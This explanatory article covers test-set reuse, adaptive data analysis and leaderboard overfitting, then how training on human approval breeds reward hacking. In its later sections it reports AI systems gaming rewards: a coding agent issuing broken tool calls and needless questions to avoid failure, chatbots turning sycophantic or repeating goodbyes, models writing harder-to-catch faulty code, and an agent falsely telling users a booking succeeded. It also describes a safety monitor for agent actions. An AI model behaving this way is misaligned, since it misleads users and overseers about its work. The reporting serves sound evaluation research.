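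If the autonomy gate requires 92%, each of these 20 versions has roughly a 10% chance of passing by luck, but the best of them has a nearly 90% chance. On a holdout of 50 refunds, the best score would average about 97%.

These figures assume that the versions make unrelated mistakes. Versions of one agent usually fail on many of the same refunds, which brings the best score closer to 90%. If some versions are truly better, choosing the one with the highest score is a sensible way to find them, but its score will still tend to be too high. Testing that version once on fresh cases gives an unbiased figure.

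Selection alone is manageable because the margin of error grows slowly with the number of versions. If the engineer fixes k versions before seeing any score, the chance that at least one score on n cases is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 400 refunds and 95% confidence, this cautious bound gives a margin of 9.1 points for 20 versions and 11.9 points for 2,000.

### Building each version from earlier scores

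Engineers rarely prepare every version in advance. They reword an instruction, check the score, keep the change if the score rises, and try something else if it falls. The tenth version then depends on nine earlier scores, which depend on the 400 refunds. The bound above no longer applies, because it assumes that nobody used the test cases to design the versions. For this reason, the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

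Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far someone can push a score using nothing but earlier scores. They studied competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. When every answer is yes or no, their majority-vote attack has four steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
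3. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists gave, and submit the result.

With 400 questions and 100 random lists, about 50 lists do better than chance and are kept. Each is right on about 52% of the questions. These small advantages add up when the lists vote, so the combined list is right on about 61% of the 400 questions. On new questions it is right half the time, because the answers were random guesses.

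| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% | 50% |

The false gain from voting is of order √(k/n) for k lists and n questions, so quadrupling the number of lists roughly doubles it. The false gain from picking the best single list grows much more slowly as lists are added. Only the last submission in the voting attack depends on earlier scores, so one round of adaptation is enough to inflate the score.

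Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated leaderboard that scored 4,000 of 12,000 answers. The final list scored well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores stops the attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, which for 400 refunds would mean reporting scores to the nearest 5 points or coarser. At the time, Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places.

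Ordinary work can produce a result similar to that of submitting random answers, which nobody at the shop would do. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who builds a classifier from 10,000 attributes, all of them pure noise, using 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. The analyst finds the attributes that seem related to the label in the same direction in both sets, then combines the 500 with the strongest relationship in the training data. Any such classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. An engineer who tries hundreds of small changes to an agent's instructions and keeps those that help on both sets is following much the same procedure.

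### Why noise protects a holdout

Adaptive data analysis is the theory of what stays statistically valid when later questions depend on earlier answers from the same data. The same group of researchers founded it with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). They asked how many cases a holdout needs in order to answer m questions, each about an average such as a version's agreement rate, to within a tolerance τ:

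- If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number of cases grows with log m / τ².
- If each question may depend on earlier answers and the holdout returns exact averages, the number can grow in proportion to m, which is no better than collecting a new holdout for every question.
- If the holdout adds random noise to each answer, the number grows roughly with √m.

Differential privacy explains why a less exact answer can be more trustworthy. Computer scientists developed this property to protect people's records. An algorithm has it if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. An engineer who sees only such an algorithm's outputs can't build a version that depends much on any particular refund in the holdout. A version would have to depend on particular refunds to fit the holdout's peculiarities, so its score there must stay close to its score on new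 cases, however cleverly the engineer uses the answers.

#### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The engineer may use the training set freely but can consult the holdout only through the algorithm, which has a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget. For each version, it does the following:

1. Calculate the version's score on the training set and on the holdout.
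2. Add random noise to the threshold, then compare it with the gap between the two scores.
3. If the gap is within the threshold, return the training score. The engineer learns only that the holdout roughly confirms it.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, because they only confirm a number that the engineer could already calculate. Without noise in the threshold, a version could fall so close to the limit that one refund would decide the answer. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it grows faster with the number of times a version has overfitted. In Dwork and colleagues' simulation with meaningless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%.

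The refund shop would have to adapt this method, because an agent fine-tuned on the clerk's corrections may score nearly 100% on its training cases. Almost every query would then exceed the threshold and use up the budget. The guarantee also holds if the first estimate comes from somewhere other than the training set, so the shop could take that estimate from a second set of refunds that the engineer is allowed to study but never trains on.

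Small organisations face a more basic obstacle, the size of their datasets. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the proven guarantees are often no better than those from dividing the holdout into pieces and using each piece once. They are better only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large. If the shop divided 400 refunds among 20 versions, each version would get 20, which is too few to be useful. Rogers and colleagues propose Guess and Check, in which the analyst supplies an estimate and a margin of error, and the method checks them against a separate holdout. Wrong guesses widen later margins, so the margins widen little for an analyst who rarely overfits.

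#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder algorithm, protects less but is simpler, because it tracks only the best score so far. If a new score is better than the previous best by at least a set margin, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

With a margin of 1 point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, even if an entrant submits a million versions, so the published scores contain little information about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Because that competition had little overfitting, the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm but doesn't show that it prevents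 overfitting.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs about a million test cases to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in the worst case. By the same rule of thumb, with 400 refunds the error could be about 14 percentage points. The paper also warns that an entrant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. A company could defeat it the same way by accident if several teams each kept their own record of the best score on a shared holdout. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a modified majority-vote attack succeeded against the plain Ladder, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly stopped it. For 400 refunds, that standard deviation would be 15 percentage points, enough to hide any improvement the shop is likely to make.

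### Evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm

The theory describes the damage a determined opponent could do by reusing a holdout. Researchers found far less damage when they checked famous test sets that thousands of people had reused for years.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new versions of two of these sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which test whether a program can recognise what a picture shows. They then tested about a decade's worth of models on the new pictures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original set for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

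Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder, and the pattern of those drops suggests that overfitting was not the cause. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old pictures, later models should have lost the most, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old ImageNet pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the models kept almost the same order. Recht and colleagues could also recover nearly the original scores by using only the easiest of their new pictures.

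Kaggle offers a cleaner test because each competition has a second hidden set from the same source, used only for the final ranking. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two sets across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this result as a deep surprise to its authors.

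One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who react only when a version clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Another is that models trained on the same task tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less random variation to exploit. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a reused test is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers, but a refund decision has only two, pay or refuse.

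#### Tuning directly on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured what happens when researchers deliberately break the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. For each type of model, they drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They compared the combination that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

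Choosing settings on the test set raised the reported score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small paraphrase-recognition task. Rerunning the experiment with different random splits usually changed the score by more than that. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, the two methods didn't differ, almost always because they picked the same settings. The ranking of model types barely changed on any task. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* similarly found no harm from tuning in about 60% of the runs it examined.

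Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their evidence supports this for comparing models. It applies less to an engineer who builds each version from earlier scores, because their random search drew every combination independently. The study therefore measures selection like that in the example with 20 versions, not the adaptation in the majority-vote attack. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they didn't measure how inflation builds up when many groups reuse a test for years.

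As with leakage, stable rankings are little reassurance for an autonomy gate, because a rise of 1.5 points can still push an agent over its fixed threshold. The reassuring studies also mostly used large test sets. Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet set has 10,000 pictures, whereas some published autonomy gates use 50 decisions, so few that chance alone moves a score by several points.

### When a test has many criteria

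The explanation based on the Ladder assumes that everyone is trying to improve one score, but an autonomy gate may consider several, such as agreement, speed, tone and the number of serious errors. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the protection can fail when there are several scores.

Suppose one version of the refund agent has an error rate of 10% on damaged goods and 90% on late deliveries. A second has 40% on both, and a third has 90% and 10%. Each is best for some weighting of the two kinds of refund, so a leaderboard that supports every weighting has to publish all three results. With more criteria, more versions can be best for some weighting, and the engineer learns more about the hidden cases from each new result.

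Allouah and Duchi calculate how large the test set must be in the worst case to report the best score reliably after k submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with log k, as it does with one score. But once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, the size grows with √k, the same rate as for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. It still grows at that rate if the evaluator hides the scores and names only an approximate winner.

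They then attacked archived results from four public tests of language models, each with five to ten criteria. Their attacker built "routers", which send each question to one of two existing models according to a random rule. After submitting thousands of routers, the attacker combined the promising ones by majority vote. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

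| Test | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

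The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best result and the best result on held-out questions. In 90% of trials, it was no larger than the figure shown. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. Each test had 250 trials, and no final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any of them.

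Richer feedback led to more false winners on every test. Even with scalar feedback, where the attacker saw only new overall records, almost half of the attacks on average produced a false winner. Publishing only improvements above a minimum margin helped. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false winners to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins eventually hid real improvements too.

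The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other tests, all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons shaped later models and checking whether the gains persist on new questions.

### REUSE: counting every possible history

Automated development makes large numbers of submissions more plausible. An AI agent can propose hundreds of changes to its own instructions or code and test each one on the same cases. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, describe a procedure called REUSE for deciding which changes to keep. They call a change that passes but brings no real improvement a false promotion, and identify three causes:

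- **Selection within a round.** The best of several candidates probably owes part of its lead to luck.
- **Repeated testing.** Over enough rounds, even a strict test will eventually pass a candidate that is no better.
- **Adaptive dependence.** Later candidates build on earlier results from the same cases.

Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used fresh cases, and standard statistical corrections account for both. Adaptive dependence arises only when cases are reused, and those corrections don't account for it.

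#### How the procedure works

REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on the same fixed set of cases. It counts the cases that only the candidate gets right and those that only the current system gets right. If the candidate were no better, the number of these cases it gets right would behave like the number of heads in as many fair coin tosses, or tend to be lower. The candidate passes if its result would be unlikely enough under that assumption. If several pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest gain.

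The process that proposes changes learns only which candidate REUSE promoted, if any. It never sees a score or a list of failed cases. This restriction makes it possible to count everything that the process could have learned. Suppose there are K candidates per round and p promotions in the first t − 1 rounds. The number of possible histories is then C(t−1, p) × K^p, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with promotions. Within any one history, the next candidates don't depend on the test cases in any other way, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE divides its total permitted error α among all the tests that could occur in all the histories. Each test receives:

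δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

These allowances add up to no more than α, so with α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. The method accounts for what each decision reveals, which hiding the scores alone would not do.

However, later candidates need much stronger evidence. Suppose the shop tests one candidate at a time on its 400 refunds, with α at 5%, and splits each allowance equally between the test and estimating the size of the gain, as REUSE permits. The current agent gets 40 refunds wrong. The first candidate can pass by fixing 8 of them without introducing new errors. If one of the first 19 candidates passes, the twentieth has to fix 21 errors without introducing new ones, although at most 32 remain. A holdout of this size can support perhaps one or two promotions.

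#### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset about types of forest. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, tried to improve a program that predicts whether a patch of land has one particular type of cover. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers used 50,000 cases for training, 20,000 for development feedback, and either 2,000 or 10,000 for a reused evaluation set. They used a further 50,000 cases, which no method could consult, to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. They ran every method 30 times with each size of evaluation set.

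The table shows five of the eight methods. "Best of K" promotes whichever candidate gains most, and "Elite" searches from a group of the best candidates so far. The PACE-style method tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style method divides that 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run.

| Method | Real gain, 2,000 cases | Promotions per run, 2,000 cases | False promotions in 30 runs, 2,000 cases | Real gain, 10,000 cases | False promotions in 30 runs, 10,000 cases |
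|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Elite | 6.72 points | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 points | 59 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 points | 0 |

At the smaller size, 20.7% of Elite's promotions were false, the highest share of any method. REUSE made no false promotions, and its final systems were about as good as the best from the other methods.

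The false promotions did little harm to the finished product. Best of K made 75 of them and still ended with the same real gain as REUSE. Its evaluation set overstated that gain by only 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE, which fits the reassuring evidence from Kaggle. REUSE's advantage is that an organisation can trust each promotion, which matters more for an autonomy gate than for a competition.

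The experiment also doesn't show that correcting for adaptive dependence prevented false promotions, because the Bonferroni-style method ignores that dependence and also made none. Avoiding them left that method with a much smaller gain than REUSE with 2,000 cases, but its gain came close to REUSE's with 10,000. REUSE made only about 96 promotions in its 30 runs with 2,000 cases, so zero errors is compatible with a true false-promotion rate of around 3%. The stronger support for REUSE is its mathematical guarantee, which doesn't rest on this one task. Sun and colleagues leave to future work larger agent tasks and the control of safety and cost alongside the main score.

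#### Records already used for training

The guarantee assumes that the evaluation set is independent of the development data, the starting system and any randomness in the search. Sun and colleagues describe this set as a fresh sample that plays no part in development. Review records often violate this assumption.

The refund shop has already fine-tuned its agent on 27 disagreements from its first 200 reviewed refunds. If it now loads those 200 refunds into REUSE as the evaluation set, the starting agent already depends on the test data. Hiding the scores from then on doesn't remove that dependence, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is also lost if the shop leaves the 27 disagreements out of the evaluation set but its engineers wrote the agent's instructions after reading the other 173 cases.

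A new set of refunds would satisfy the assumption if it has no links to the training records. REUSE would then certify improvements in whatever the shop scores. If the shop scores agreement with the clerk, a certified improvement means that the clerk will agree more often, but the decisions may not be more correct.

### Anthropic's 52 overeager actions

These conditions are hard to meet with real safety cases. In March 2026, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code missed 17% of the 52 real actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

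Anthropic also used the set during development. The check has a fast first stage that flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage that reconsiders them. The developers tuned the first stage on the 52 actions so that it would miss fewer than the second. They also used the set to compare designs, including one that showed the check the agent's own messages and tool results. After examining the misses, they tried to fix them by rewording the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed its benefits.

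A miss rate of 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions, and the usual 95% interval for sampling error alone runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval assumes the developers had not used the cases to design the check, so it doesn't account for any effect of the tuning.

The tuning probably makes the 17% miss rate too low, by an unknown amount. If the developers had picked the best of five equally good designs with unrelated errors, a best result of 17% would suggest a true miss rate of about 24%. The real effect could well be smaller, because designs built on the same model tend to miss the same actions. Anthropic also considered more than the miss rate when choosing a design. It rejected a version that saw only the agent's tool calls, which missed fewer dangerous actions, because that version also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

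Because of the reuse, the 17% miss rate describes performance on a development set. An organisation deciding whether to remove human approval needs a figure from cases that played no part in the design, and Anthropic later retested the check on a third-party set. The reuse doesn't imply that the check had memorised the 52 actions, since Anthropic describes adjusting the check's instructions and design, not training a model on them. Nor does it imply that the check is ineffective. Anthropic is unlikely to have tuned the check until the number looked good, since it published a 17% miss rate and called it "the honest number".

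How the 52 actions entered the set may matter as much as the tuning. An action could be included only if somebody noticed it, so the set contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. The check may miss those at a higher or lower rate, and even careful statistical analysis of the existing cases can't show which.

Even an untouched set of 52 actions would support very few decisions. Under REUSE, with the same settings as in the refund example, the first proposed change to the check would have to catch at least 8 of the 9 missed actions while still catching the other 43. Anthropic says it will keep expanding the set. If it freezes a version of the check before collecting the next actions, and scores that version on them before using them for tuning, the estimate will be free of this bias.

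## When the reviewer's approval becomes the training target

Leaked answers and a reused holdout both inflate a system's score on particular cases, so testing a frozen version on fresh cases exposes the problem. Fresh cases don't help when training has taught the system what its reviewers accept. Suppose the refund clerk rarely questions a proposal that cites a clause of the returns policy. If the shop trains its agent to win approval, the agent may learn to cite a clause whether or not it applies. The clerk will keep accepting such proposals, so agreement will stay high however many fresh refunds the shop tests. The shop will accurately estimate how often the clerk approves, but approval will have become a worse guide to whether the refunds are right.

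An agent fine-tuned on the clerk's corrections keeps the errors the clerk can't see, but it has little incentive to make other errors harder to spot. Training on the clerk's approval creates that incentive. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which gives each output a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. If approval is the reward, a convincing version of a mistake earns more than a clumsy version of the same mistake.

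In one of the earlier examples of 92% agreement, the agent was wrong on 10% of refunds and the clerk caught 60% of its errors. If those errors become so plausible that the clerk catches only 20% of them, agreement rises to 96%, although the agent is wrong just as often. The share of refunds in which an error gets past the clerk doubles, from 4% to 8%.

### Proxies

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. A reviewer's approval is a proxy for correctness, and often a good one, since being right is an obvious way to get approved. But reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the proxy, and correctness is only one way to do that. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

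Programming assistants are a simple example because developers accept or reject their suggestions all day. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its assistant, Copilot, for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A programmer will accept a closing bracket nearly every time and a twenty-line function only sometimes, though the function saves far more work. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Its new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. However, an early version trained by reinforcement learning padded its suggestions with unnecessary comments, so the engineers began penalising them.

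A rising acceptance rate can also come from showing people less. Cursor makes a code editor in which a model called Tab suggests the programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training Tab on users' responses. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

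0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79. Cursor wanted this result because unwanted suggestions interrupt people's work. But a manager would be mostly wrong to conclude from the higher rate that the model wrote better code.

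### Cursor's real-time training

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its model for agents that edit files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, meaning the latest saved version of the model, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
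3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to earn more reward.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again.

The speed matters because rewards are most informative about the model version that received them, and training on an older version's behavior makes it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Cursor says it uses real people because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

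Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Apart from speed, these gains are in user reactions, the same kind of evidence that supplied the rewards. The tests used new work, so there is no reason to suspect leakage, and they support the claim that users reacted more favorably. Edits that stay in the code are also better evidence than a click on "accept", because people delete code that soon turns out to be broken. But a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for years, and Cursor doesn't report whether the edits that stayed were correct.

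Frequent releases would also complicate an autonomy gate. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a week of approvals would cover more than 30 versions of the model, and none would be the version being considered for promotion. Cursor does not propose using the figures for such a gate.

#### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

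The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

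In both cases, the difficult tasks were no longer among those users judged. Suppose an agent receives 80 routine requests and 20 hard ones, and users would accept its work on 76 of the routine requests and 8 of the hard ones.

| What the agent does with the 20 hard requests | Results judged | Results accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts them all | 100 | 84 | 84% | 84 |
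| Avoids them all, through broken calls or questions that lead nowhere | 80 | 76 | 95% | 76 |
| Asks useful questions; 15 users answer and 12 accept the result | 95 | 88 | 93% | 88 |

The evasive agent has the highest acceptance rate but gets the least done. The agent that asks useful questions gets the most done, but its acceptance rate is slightly lower. Dividing acceptances by all requests ranks the three agents correctly. The refund agent could also raise its acceptance rate through evasion, by asking every difficult customer for another photograph so that the clerk has no decision to correct. A gate that also checks how often the agent abstains, as the CHAP proposal does, might detect this, provided the log counts unanswered questions and failed calls as abstentions.

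#### Are real users harder to fool?

Cursor accepts that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argues that hacks are also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes a bug report that engineers can use to improve the training.

That is plausible for failures users can see. Someone whose agent keeps sending broken commands will notice that nothing has happened. But according to Cursor, the company discovered the excess questions by monitoring edit rates. The argument is weaker still for silent defects, since users can't report faults they never discover. Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and many faults take longer to appear. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback,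 because users will judge a finished result.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. This is true, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it did not.

### When people like worse answers

Meta measured what happens when approval rises and quality falls. Users of its chatbot can react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, which predicts how people will judge an answer, on a million examples of messages with and without a Love reaction. They first used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to attract Love reactions. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions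 when real users tried it. The team therefore recommended using the reward model, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release.

They then used the same reward model as a training reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained two versions, a moderate one that gave this reward a weight of 0.1 and an aggressive one that gave it 0.3. An A/B test compared both with a baseline trained without this reward, using at least a million prompts for each version.

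| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react that way at the end of a pleasant conversation. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, including to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

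The reward model still predicted Love reactions correctly, at least in direction, after the team had trained on it. But Love reactions and helpfulness diverged, and a larger A/B test would only have measured Love reactions more precisely. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a Love reaction, so the 28% increase took the rate to 0.128%, and the 95% interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The helpfulness score also came from a reward model trained on human judgments, but those judgments were made by trained annotators comparing answers.

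#### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A similar fault reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

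Before release, automated tests gave generally positive results, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had reacted well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the version won its A/B tests because people returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

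Approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. OpenAI later concluded that its A/B tests weren't measuring the right things to reveal the problem. Testing more users on the same measures would not have fixed this. The company can't say how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

The episode also partly supports Cursor's argument about real users. OpenAI saw the problem clearly by the Sunday after launch through monitoring that included user feedback, and it began restoring the old version on Monday. Real use exposed the fault, but only after the update had reached the public. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on expert judgment, even when A/B tests look good.

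### Errors that become harder to catch

Meta's and OpenAI's experiences show that people can prefer a worse answer. An autonomy gate faces a further danger if training makes reviewers less able to recognise a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's judgments, then trains the main model to score highly on the reward model.

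Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. They trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model built from general preferences and one with a reward model built from judgments of this task. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how reviewers in a pilot study had checked code. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version they were judging.

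| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns use only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the difference. The share of faulty programs that reviewers caught fell from 70.4% to 52.1%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer thought of. On the story questions, the model backed wrong answers with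 more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

#### A failed replication

The study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the training was far from ordinary. The software cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

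They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer set-up but shortened the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault because the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

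*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to check a long source. But their original paper presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either choice.

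The critique seriously weakens the claim about ordinary training. The human results remain valid for the models people judged, and they show that training can lower reviewers' catch rate when the reward comes from someone who can't check the answer. Some review queues work this way. If the clerk sees the agent's summary of a complaint but not the customer's photographs, approval can reward only a convincing summary. If both the agent and the clerk can see the photographs, the easiest way to win approval may be to get the refund right, as it apparently was in the corrected experiment.

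#### Failures that users cannot see

An earlier study by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, supports the general worry. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings. One agent tried to book tickets with a tool that always returned an error the users could not see. The users gave poor ratings when the agent admitted the failure. Over several rounds of training, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

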